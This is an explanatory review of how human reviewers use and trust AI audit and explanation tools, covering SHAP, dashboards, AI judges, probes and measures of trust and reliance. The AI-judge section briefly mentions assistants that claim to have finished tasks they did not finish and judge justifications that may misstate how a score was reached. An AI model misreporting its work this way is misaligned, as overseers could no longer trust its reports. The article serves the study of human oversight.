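# How well human reviewers use and trust AI audit and explanation tools

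## What are reviewers asked to do with audit and explanation tools?

An AI audit is an evaluation of how well, how fairly or how safely an AI system works, usually by people who did not build it. Many AI policies now call for such audits, including the European Union's Digital Services Act and New York City's rules on hiring. A large model consists of millions or billions of numbers, which nobody can judge by reading, so people use software to check it. An audit tool tests a system, or organises, scores or summarises the results of tests. An explanation tool shows why a model gave an output. A reviewer is anyone who uses the results of either kind of tool to judge an AI system (the "audited system") or one of its outputs. For example, a reviewer may decide whether to accept one diagnosis, or whether a hospital should use the diagnostic model at all.

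In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 resources for audit work and interviewed 35 practitioners. Nearly half of the resources help auditors set standards, mostly through statements of principle and checklists. Close to a third, including the explanation and fairness software, analyse performance. Only two help auditors communicate results. Collection ended in September 2023, and the catalogue has no separate category for AI judges or for probes of a model's internal activity, which auditors of language models now also use.

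### Feature attributions and interpretable models

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. SHAP, a widely used attribution tool, bases its calculation on the Shapley value, a 1953 game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose a bank's model uses three features to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will default, and that its estimate averages 20% over past applicants but is 40% for this one. SHAP might divide the 20-point difference among the features as follows.

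| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Base value (average estimate) | 20 |
| Several missed payments | +25 |
| High income | −10 |
| Large existing debt | +5 |
| Prediction for this applicant | 40 |

The 25 points for missed payments are an average. The method adds the three features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one changes the estimate. Missed payments add 22 points if they come before the debt (for example, from 20% to 42%) and 28 if they come after it (from 22% to 50%). The second figure is higher because this model raises its estimate more for the two together than for the sum of their separate effects. Each case covers three of the six possible orders, so the average is 25.

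SHAP's *waterfall plot* draws such a table as a staircase from the base value to the prediction, with red bars for positive contributions and blue bars for negative. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular modelling library, the plot uses log-odds by default. On that scale, a contribution of +1 raises a 50% chance to 73% but a 5% chance only to about 13%.

The table doesn't show that paying off the debt would make this applicant less likely to default. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn against this kind of inference in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, which is part of SHAP's documentation. They simulated subscribers to a product and trained a model to predict who would renew. Customers who reported more bugs got higher predictions, because people who need the product both report more bugs and renew more often. A company that read the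 attribution as causal would wrongly conclude that adding bugs would help it keep customers. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one made renewal less likely.

A strange attribution does not prove that the model is faulty. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulated patients who ate breakfast before a blood glucose test. Carbohydrates at breakfast had no effect on who had diabetes, yet they received negative Shapley values, as if a heavy breakfast protected against the disease. The values were negative because a high glucose reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after a big breakfast. Using the breakfast data this way is statistically sound, so a reviewer who flagged it as an error would be wrong.

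The numbers in the table also don't show how much the estimate would change if one feature were removed. The table assigns 25 points to the missed payments, but removing them lowers the bank's estimate from 40% to 12%, a drop of 28 points. The size of the drop can also depend on how the software replaces the missing feature. It may use an average value, values from other applicants, or values that fit the applicant's remaining features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method rests on choices like this, which users rarely see. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. The table also doesn't show whether 40% is the right estimate.

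An interpretable model removes one layer of this difficulty, since the reviewer looks at the model itself and not at an approximation. A generalised additive model computes a separate score for each feature and adds the scores up:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here β₀ is a constant and g converts the prediction y to the scale on which the scores add. In InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, a modern version, each function f is a lookup table, and the reviewer sees one curve per feature, covering the feature's whole range. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a physician editing such a model, which was built on records of 26,564 patients and predicted whether children needed treatment for sepsis. The temperature curve had the medically expected U-shape, with higher risk for both fever and hypothermia. The physician smoothed out a peak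 near 96°F that had no physiological reason and a dip between 103 and 104°F that perhaps reflected delays in treatment.

A curve can still show an association that is not causal. Wang and colleagues also describe pneumonia models in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients sooner. The curve matched the data, but a hospital that used it to decide on admissions could have turned away people who needed care.

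### Dashboards, AI judges and probes

A dashboard puts the test results for a whole system on one screen. Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard combines accuracy and fairness figures with attributions, a map of where errors cluster, and "what-if" changes to individual inputs, and it exports a PDF scorecard for managers and compliance staff. The dashboard is useful largely because it breaks results down by group. A single accuracy figure can hide groups for which a model fails more often, as Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* points out.

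*Performing a Fairness Assessment*, the guide to the open-source fairness library Fairlearn, includes a small example of what a reviewer sees: a table of several rates for eighteen people in three groups. One is the false positive rate, the share of people with a true label of "no" whom the model marks "yes". It is 1.00 for group a and 0.00 for group b, so the summary line gives a difference of 1.00, the largest possible. The guide recommends adding a column of counts so that readers can spot noise, and the counts for these two groups are four and six people. But the false positive rate uses only people whose true label is "no", and the raw data have two in group a and one in group b. The difference of 1.00 is therefore based on three people, which the count column doesn't show.

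Auditors use AI judges for systems that produce text or take actions, where the raw evidence may be tens of thousands of transcripts. The judge is a language model that receives a transcript and a written standard, such as "the assistant claimed to have finished a task that it had not finished", and returns a score or a flag, often with a short justification and a quoted passage. Transcript-analysis tools add search, grouping and summaries, so a reviewer might see a list of 140 flagged conversations out of 20,000, sorted by type of failure. The reviewer can find false alarms by opening the flagged conversations, but any misses are among the other 19,860, which the reviewer has little reason to open. The reviewer also needs to check the justification, because it is generated text too and may not describe how the judge arrived at its score.

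As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those activations to detect some property, such as whether a statement is false. The reviewer typically sees the text with a score on each word. Related methods break activations into thousands of components and label each one with a guess, made by a person or another model, at what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. A high probe score shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model used it. To test whether it did, researchers have to alter the activations and check whether the output changes.

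### Who the reviewers are

Much of this software was designed for data scientists, who build and debug models. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, most of them data scientists, and found them uneasy about attribution tools. One complained that LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, gave very different results on each run. In experiments, some data scientists have also misread these tools despite their skill with statistics.

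Specialist auditors are people who evaluate AI systems for a living or have trained to do so. Hong and colleagues heard about auditors who check that a model meets legal requirements, while the practitioners Ojewale and colleagues studied came from engineering, law, journalism, advocacy and government. Many auditors work outside the company that made the system and struggle to get the data they need before they can use any tool.

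Domain experts, such as the physician with the sepsis model, know the subject and can see that a curve makes no medical sense, but may know little about how the software drew it. Lay auditors have no professional training in AI evaluation or the subject. They may be ordinary users who report a harmful output, or members of a community that the system affects. Auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that lay auditors help them anticipate a broader range of harms, but the catalogue held few tools designed for working with them. These categories can overlap. For example, one of the data scientists Hong and colleagues interviewed was a medical doctor.

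### Trust in the tool and trust in the audited system

Usability is how effectively and efficiently people can do a given task with a tool, and how satisfied they are with it. A dashboard that people learn quickly and enjoy still has poor usability for auditing if they draw wrong conclusions about the model.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a tool or system will perform well when the outcome is uncertain. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from trustworthiness, the property of a system that would justify trust, and from reliance, the behaviour of following a tool's output. Trust alone does not determine reliance. In older automation research that the paper reviews, operators left a system unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct outputs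 and reject wrong ones, and researchers have several formulas for it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. More trust helps only with under-reliance and can make over-reliance worse.

Reviewers in an audit decide how much to trust both the tool and the system being audited, and the right level of trust can differ between the two.

| | The audited system is good | The audited system is bad |
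|---|---|---|
| **The tool is sound** | The tool finds no serious fault. Trust in both should rise. | The tool exposes the fault. Trust in the tool should rise and trust in the system should fall. |
| **The tool is unsound** | The tool raises a false alarm, or gives a clean result by luck. Trust in the tool should fall, and the verdict on the system needs other evidence. | The tool misses the fault, or finds it by luck. Trust in the tool should fall, and the verdict on the system needs other evidence. |

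The asthma curve belongs at the top right, because a physician who spots it has good reason to trust the curves more and the model less. Sarpong and Commey's example of an unsound tool is guided backpropagation, a method that produces heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues tested it by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers. An explanation of the model should change substantially after that, but the heat maps did not, so a reviewer could have studied one closely and learned almost nothing about the network.

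A clean result looks the same at the top left and the bottom right. To tell them apart, the reviewer needs evidence about the tool from outside the audit. One way to get it is to plant a known fault, called a seeded error, in the material and see whether anyone catches it. Bastings and colleagues, whose protocol Sarpong and Commey describe, planted give-away words in the training data of text classifiers, confirmed that the models depended on them, and then checked whether attribution methods ranked those words near the top.

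Much writing about explanation tools blurs the two kinds of trust. Microsoft suggests sharing the dashboard's scorecard with colleagues "to build trust and get their approval", which is appropriate only if the model deserves approval. Visser and colleagues find that many studies also expect explanations to increase trust, but the results are mixed. One reason they discuss is that an explanation may reveal a problem that users would otherwise have missed. If researchers measure only how much participants trust "the AI", they would count the resulting drop in trust as a failure, even though the explanation helped participants find the problem.

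### Automation bias, and the step from single cases to whole systems

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: people overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its advice when the advice is wrong. They do so partly because they like mental shortcuts and believe the machine's judgement is better than their own. A reviewer using an AI judge may therefore never open the transcripts it didn't flag, or may report a false alarm as a finding. The European Union's AI Act mentions the bias by name. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not be enough, because the design of the task also matters.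 *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged, which made catching a mistake more work than letting it pass.

The strength of the bias among professionals is less certain. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias gave domain experts a task that fitted their work. The survey attributes much of the difference to incentive, which is plausible, but the experts also had knowledge that the online workers lacked.

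Most experiments in this field, including nearly all of those on automation bias, test advice on single cases. The participant sees one patient or defendant with the AI's recommendation, sometimes with an explanation, and then decides. The researcher knows the right answer and can count mistakes over dozens of decisions. Because the recommendation comes from the system whose quality is in question, these studies mostly measure reliance on that system, with the explanation as an aid. An auditor who must reach a verdict on a whole system relies instead on the audit tool, and has to choose what to test, judge whether the sample is large enough, and decide how many failures are too many. There may be no agreed right answer to score the verdict against.

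Results from one setting could mislead about the other in either direction. An auditor has more chances to notice a pattern. A physician could easily miss a small negative number beside "asthma" in a single patient's attribution, but the same effect stands out when the physician sees how asthma shifts the predictions for every patient. However, an auditor who wrongly accepts a clean dashboard lets the fault through in every case the system later handles, rather than in the one case affected by wrongly accepting a single recommendation.

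## How can appropriate trust be measured?

To measure whether reliance is appropriate, a researcher has to know both what the reviewer did and which of the tool's outputs were correct. Asking people how much they trust the system is much easier. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires.

### Trust questionnaires

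The most widely used questionnaire is a scale for trust in automation that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate its 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Jian and colleagues found that the two sets of ratings were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95. Many later researchers have therefore reversed the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averaged all 12 into one trust score.

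Scharowski and colleagues tested whether this works for AI. They showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system behaved well and the other badly (the bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000). Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one. The correlation between trust and distrust was only −0.70, and a statistical model with two factors fitted the answers better than a model with one. The researchers recommend reporting both scores and never combining them.

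Combining trust and distrust into one score can hide a difference that matters in an audit. Suppose a reviewer has learned that an AI judge is good at spotting insults but poor at spotting factual errors. The reviewer gives a 5 to every statement, whether it expresses trust or distrust, for a combined score of 4.2. A second reviewer has barely used the tool and gives every statement a 3, for a combined score of 3.8. The scores are nearly the same, although the first reviewer has strong and specific opinions about the tool and the second has hardly any.

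The evidence for two factors isn't conclusive. The better model still missed one of the three cut-offs for good fit that Scharowski and colleagues adopted, and they acknowledge that the two factors may appear only because people respond differently to negatively worded statements. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors but thought the 12 ratings were consistent enough to average. Reporting the scores separately is safer, since a reader can combine them later.

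McGrath and colleagues also produced a short version for studies that need to measure trust repeatedly without interrupting the work. It keeps only three statements, about the person's confidence in the AI, the AI's reliability and whether the person can trust it. All three are positive, so the short version doesn't measure distrust separately.

None of these questionnaires shows whether trust is appropriate. A trust score of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate, so researchers can't tell whether it is too high for a tool that is right 85% of the time. At most, they can check whether people give better tools higher scores.

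Trust scores are also an uncertain guide to behaviour. In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, statistical models that included the trust score explained at least 70% of the variation in people's intentions to follow an AI system. But the participants were saying what they would do in an imaginary situation they had read about, and people don't always do what they intend. In the experiment described in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, participants made real decisions with an automated aid that became more reliable over time for one group and less reliable for another. Participants came to depend more on the improving aid and less on the declining one, but the trust they reported didn't change in either group, so a questionnaire alone would have missed their response to the change in reliability.

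In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who reported more trust agreed with the AI more often overall, with a correlation of 0.43. However, the paper reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups that saw different explanations. Differences between the groups or a reporting error could explain the reversal. Either way, the overall correlation is weak evidence that trust scores show how much people rely on the AI.

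### Comparing decisions with the right answers

The alternative is to observe what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 peer-reviewed experiments since 2018, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance, or over- and under-reliance, from people's decisions. Twenty tested novices, mostly paid online workers, and only two tested people with experience of the subject or of AI. The typical task was to judge a single case, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or which species a bird belonged to. The measures therefore come from settings quite different from professional auditing.

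Raees and Papangelis sort the studies by three views of what appropriate reliance means. An invented example shows how they differ. A reviewer reads 100 transcripts of a chatbot's conversations and decides whether each contains a failure. For each one, the reviewer then sees an AI judge's verdict and gives a final answer. The reviewer's initial answers are right on 65 transcripts, and the AI judge is right on 85.

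| Reviewer's first answer | Tool's verdict | Final answer | Transcripts | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 55 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
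| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |

Ten of the 22 studies take the traditional view, which is based only on the tool's verdict and the final answer, so every agreement with a wrong verdict counts as over-reliance. In the second row, five mistakes count as over-reliance even though the reviewer had already made the same mistakes alone and there is no sign that the tool caused them.

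Schemmer and colleagues proposed the appropriateness view in 2023, and ten other studies use it. It covers only the 40 transcripts on which the reviewer and the tool first disagreed, and it yields two numbers. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the reviewer corrected their answer, out of those where the reviewer was first wrong and the tool right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the reviewer kept their answer, out of those where the reviewer was first right and the tool wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) gives the formulas for both.

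RAIR = 24 / (24 + 6) = 0.80

RSR = 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.30

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. This reviewer accepts most of the tool's corrections but also gives in to most of its mistakes. The final answers are right on 55 + 24 + 3 = 82 transcripts, which is well above the reviewer's own 65 but below the 85 the tool would have scored alone.

The remaining two studies take the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues developed to show, using odds ratios, whether a technology's influence on people is helpful or harmful. In the example, when the tool is right, the odds of wrongly holding out against it are 6 to 94 and the odds of correctly giving way to it are 24 to 76. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.20, and a value below 1 means that the tool's influence was helpful. When the tool is wrong, the odds of wrongly giving way are 7 to 93 and the odds of correctly holding out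 are 3 to 97. Their ratio is 2.4, and a value above 1 means that the influence was harmful.

There is no single formula for "over-reliance". The reviewer ended up agreeing with 12 of the tool's 15 wrong verdicts, or 80%. If we count only the wrong verdicts that the reviewer had first contradicted, the rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides the same 7 by all 40 disagreements, which gives 17.5%. A reader who compares over-reliance rates across papers without checking the denominators could easily mistake a difference in formulas for a real effect.

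RAIR and RSR also have to be read together. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after seeing an AI's advice. When the dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, an RSR of 86%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected only 139 of 1,384 answers, a RAIR of 10%. They switched in 14% of the cases where switching was a mistake and in 10% of those where it would have helped, so the high RSR mostly reflects a reluctance to change any answer rather than skill at recognising bad advice. The 139 corrections and 82 new errors gave a net gain of 57 right answers out of 5,352, which matches the average improvement of 1 percentage point that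 the paper reports.

In the same study, dermatologists who were generally more inclined to trust technology relied more on the AI, and their trust in this particular system explained at least part of the link. A higher trust score is not evidence of better judgement, because someone who follows more of the AI's advice may also follow more wrong advice.

Combining good and bad decisions into a single score of "appropriate reliance" causes a similar problem. If the reviewer in the example copied every verdict, 85% of the decisions would count as appropriate, because the tool is right 85% of the time. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the paper warns against taking this as evidence that they helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect. It found no evidence that explanations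 affected participants' likelihood of following the AI differently when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

RAIR and RSR require people to give their own answer before they see the tool's, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review had them do so. Answering first may change the behaviour being studied. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* suggests this may be why reported trust stayed flat, since people who have just answered may judge advice by comparing it with their own answer. In practice, reviewers often see the tool's verdict first, so scores from people who answered first may not apply to them.

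### Following too often, or following at the wrong times

The reviewer in the example loses 13 points against a perfect combination of human and tool, which would get 95 transcripts right (everything except the five that both got wrong). RAIR and RSR don't show how much of this loss comes from following the tool too often overall and how much from following it on the wrong transcripts. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two. They define reliance as a rate:

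reliance level = P(final answer = tool's answer | tool and reviewer first disagreed)

The reviewer switched to the tool's answer in 31 (24 + 7) of the 40 disagreements, so the reliance level is 0.775. Guo and colleagues then compare the reviewer with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the same information and makes the best possible use of it to choose between the human's answer and the tool's.

| | Transcripts right |
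|---|---|
| Baseline: always follow whichever is better overall, here the tool | 85 |
| Benchmark: make the best choice on every disagreement | 95 |
| Benchmark at the reviewer's own rate: follow the tool on exactly 31 disagreements, choosing the best 31 | 94 |
| The reviewer's actual result | 82 |

The third row is the important step. The tool was right on 30 of the disagreements, so someone who must follow it 31 times can choose those 30 and has to accept one wrong verdict as well. That costs one transcript, which is the whole loss from following too often. The other 12 points, from 94 down to 82, are the loss from failing to tell good verdicts from bad. Guo and colleagues divide both figures by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 10, so that they can compare experiments:

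reliance loss = (95 − 94) / 10 = 0.1

discrimination loss = (94 − 82) / 10 = 1.2

The two kinds of loss need different remedies. A reviewer who follows the tool too often or too seldom may not know how accurate it is, and publishing its accuracy on past cases could help. This reviewer already follows the tool at almost exactly the right rate, so a general warning to be more sceptical could gain one transcript at most. It would probably lose several, because a reviewer who can't tell which verdicts are wrong would also reject more of the right ones.

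These figures assume that the information on the screen is enough to tell every right verdict from every wrong one, which is rarely true. For example, a transcript may not show whether the chatbot really sent the email it claimed to have sent, so nobody could know which verdict to believe. If the information gave no clue about any of the 40 disagreements, the best policy would be to follow the tool on all of them and get 85 right. A reviewer who follows the tool on 31 of the 40 would then be relying on it too little rather than too much. Choosing those 31 at random would give 80.5 right answers on average, so the reviewer's 82 is only slightly better than chance.

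The truth usually lies between these extremes, and Guo and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower limit for it. For the upper limit, they treat each case as unique and let the ideal decision-maker pick the answer that turned out to be right, as the figures of 95 and 94 assume. For the lower limit, they group similar cases, find the best policy for each group, and check that it also works on data they had set aside. A careful study would report both limits.

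Applying the framework to published experiments, all on single cases, changed some of the conclusions. Bansal and colleagues had asked online workers to answer questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI of similar accuracy. Explanations did not significantly improve their results, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers. The experiment therefore could not show how well people and AI complement each other.

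Guo and colleagues point out that, in this framework, an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation contains no information beyond the case and the AI's recommendation. It can only help real people get closer to the benchmark.

### Seeded errors and signal detection

The measures so far count every mistake equally, but in an audit, missing a dangerous failure is usually worse than raising a false alarm. A reviewer can also reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar research in the 1950s, separates a reviewer's ability to tell failures from non-failures from their willingness to raise the alarm. It works well with seeded errors.

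Suppose a researcher plants faults in 20 out of 100 transcripts. The reviewer flags 12 of the 20 and also flags 8 of the 80 clean ones. The hit rate is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate is 0.10. The theory assumes that each transcript gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is, that these impressions follow a bell curve for clean transcripts and another, higher one for faulty transcripts, and that the reviewer flags everything above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

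d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer flags clean and faulty transcripts equally often.

A more suspicious reviewer might catch 17 of the 20 faults and raise 25 false alarms. The d′ is again about 1.5, so this reviewer is no better at telling faults from non-faults and has only set a lower threshold for flagging. That may be the right choice if a missed fault is dangerous and a second look takes little effort. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because the cautious reviewer would score 84%, the suspicious one 72%, and someone who flagged nothing 80%.

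The same formula can describe how well people judge a tool. Among the disagreements in the earlier example, the reviewer rejected 3 of the 10 wrong verdicts and 6 of the 30 right ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.3, which confirms that the reviewer could hardly tell wrong verdicts from right ones.

With only twenty seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval around the d′ of 1.5 runs from about 0.9 to 2.2, so a study of this size could not distinguish a mediocre reviewer from a good one. The proportion of faults matters as well. If only 1% of 20,000 transcripts were faulty and the reviewer kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, the 120 faults caught would be mixed in with 1,980 false alarms. Reviewers who know that faults are rare also tend to raise their threshold for flagging a transcript, and would miss more faults than the experiment suggests.

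The planted faults also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches crude insertions may still miss the subtle failures that a model produces by itself. The "clean" transcripts may contain real faults that the researcher didn't know about, so some of the 8 false alarms may have correctly identified real faults. Someone should reread those transcripts before counting the alarms against the reviewer.

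### Stated probabilities and the Brier score

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure the reviewer was. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. They found that, measured on a common scale, participants did better when they stated a probability than when they answered yes or no.

Probabilities also make it possible to measure calibration directly, by asking reviewers how likely it is that the tool is right and comparing the answers with how often it is. The usual score is one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

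Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. A 90% forecast adds 0.01 to the total if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

In this example, the AI judge is right on 85 of 100 transcripts, and four reviewers state how likely each verdict is to be right.

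| Stated probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.250 |
| 100% every time | 0.150 |
| 85% every time | 0.128 |
| 95% for 80 verdicts, of which 76 are right, and 45% for 20 verdicts, of which 9 are right | 0.088 |

The reviewer who always says 85% is perfectly calibrated, because the tool is right 85% of the time, but can't tell which verdicts to double-check. The last reviewer is equally well calibrated and also picked out 20 verdicts containing 11 of the tool's 15 mistakes. A good Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination, so a study should report each separately as well as the total score.

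Probabilities suit verdicts on whole systems, and researchers have also asked specialist audit teams for them. An auditor can say, for example, that there is a 70% chance a model has a hidden fault. The Brier score for that estimate is 0.09 if the fault exists and 0.49 if it doesn't. A single score reveals little about the auditor, because even one with good judgement will be wrong in about three of every ten such cases. A meaningful score requires dozens of audits in which someone eventually learns whether the fault existed.

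### When nobody knows the right answer

The measures differ in how much a researcher has to know and collect before using them.

| Measure | Known right answer | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Not needed | Separate scores for trust and distrust |
| RAIR and RSR | For every case where reviewer and tool disagree | The reviewer's answer before seeing the tool's, and enough disagreements of both kinds |
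| Guo and colleagues' framework | For every case | The same first answers, a value for each kind of outcome, and an estimate of what the available information allows |
| Signal detection | For every case, or at least for the planted faults | Enough faulty and clean items |
| Brier score | For every statement, sooner or later | Stated probabilities |

In real audits, the right answers are often unknown. Auditors use a tool because they don't already know where the faults are, and some questions, such as whether a reply was too harsh, may have no agreed answer. Researchers can have several experts label the transcripts and treat the majority view as correct, but RAIR then measures whether the reviewer moved towards the experts' view, and the experts may all make the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers developed most of these measures for tasks that have a fixed right answer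 and let people only accept or reject advice. They add that the free text of generative AI may need different measures.

Experiments with known answers may also overstate how well people judge AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science and logic questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot was no less persuasive (48%) than the always-right one (38%). A study that gives participants feedback should say so prominently, because its results may not apply to auditors who never learn whether a tool's verdicts were correct.

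Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to this line of research more generally, partly because researchers treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in much the same way, for example by counting how often people agree with an AI. If one paper uses this count as evidence of trust and another uses it as evidence of reliance, researchers can't use it to find out whether trust leads to reliance.

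The complaint is fair, but researchers can get around it by asking reviewers to state probabilities. Suppose the reviewer of the 100 transcripts had said, for each disagreement, that the tool had a 60% chance of being right. The tool was right in 75% of the disagreements, so the reviewer's trust would have been too low. Yet the reviewer followed it in 78% of them, which is about the right rate. Trust and reliance can differ in this way, and a researcher who counts only agreements would miss the difference.

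Benk and Sokol's larger objection, which is harder to answer, is that all of these measures assume the options, the goals and the standard of correctness are fixed in advance. They say Guo and colleagues' framework works only for decisions that meet these conditions. Deciding whether a transcript contains a planted fault meets them, but deciding whether a hospital should use a diagnostic model usually doesn't, because people may disagree about how many missed cases are acceptable or which patients the auditors should have tested. Benk and Sokol would judge decisions like the hospital's by the process, asking whether the people involved framed the problem to fit their goals and chose a sensible strategy. They don't propose a score for this, and they concede that most people would find it absurd to call a decision successful if it ended badly.

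## How is the usability of these tools measured?

Of the three parts of usability (effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction), satisfaction is the easiest to measure. For example, *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) describes a toolkit for complying with the EU's AI Act. The toolkit's developers held three sessions, with 3, 17 and 54 prospective users, to find out how easily they could understand and use it. To measure effectiveness, researchers need to know the right answers, as they do when measuring appropriate reliance.

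### Questionnaires on ease and workload

The best-known questionnaire is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised in 1986. People respond to ten statements on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The odd-numbered statements praise the system and the even-numbered ones criticise it, so the scoring rule treats them differently:

SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (answer − 1) for odd statements + sum of (5 − answer) for even statements]

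Each statement contributes 0 to 4 points, and the multiplication converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows one imaginary reviewer's scores for a fairness dashboard.

| Statement (shortened) | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical support | 2 | 3 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
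| 6. It is too inconsistent | 1 | 4 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 3 | 2 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 5 | 4 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 3 | 2 |

The points add up to 30, which gives a score of 75. This isn't a percentage. Researchers usually compare SUS scores with 68, roughly the average for the products they have tested, so 75 is moderately good.

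The System Usability Scale (SUS) doesn't measure whether a reviewer reached the right conclusion. A reviewer could take Fairlearn's difference of 1.00 as proof of severe bias, fail to notice that it was based on three people, and still rate their confidence 5 out of 5. The score also doesn't show what needs fixing. In *I think this is fair* (2025), people without AI expertise assessed a model's fairness, and their SUS answers indicated moderate usability. Their comments were more useful to a designer, because nine of them said that understanding the fairness metrics took considerable time and effort.

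The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988, measures how demanding the work felt. People rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, where 0 means perfect and 100 means failure. Suppose our reviewer gives 80, 5, 60, 70, 55 and 30. The simple average is 50. In the original version, people also compare the six scales in all 15 possible pairs and choose which of the two contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight. If the weights are 5, 0, 3, 4, 1 and 2, in the same order, the result is higher:

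(5×80 + 0×5 + 3×60 + 4×70 + 1×55 + 2×30) / 15 = 65

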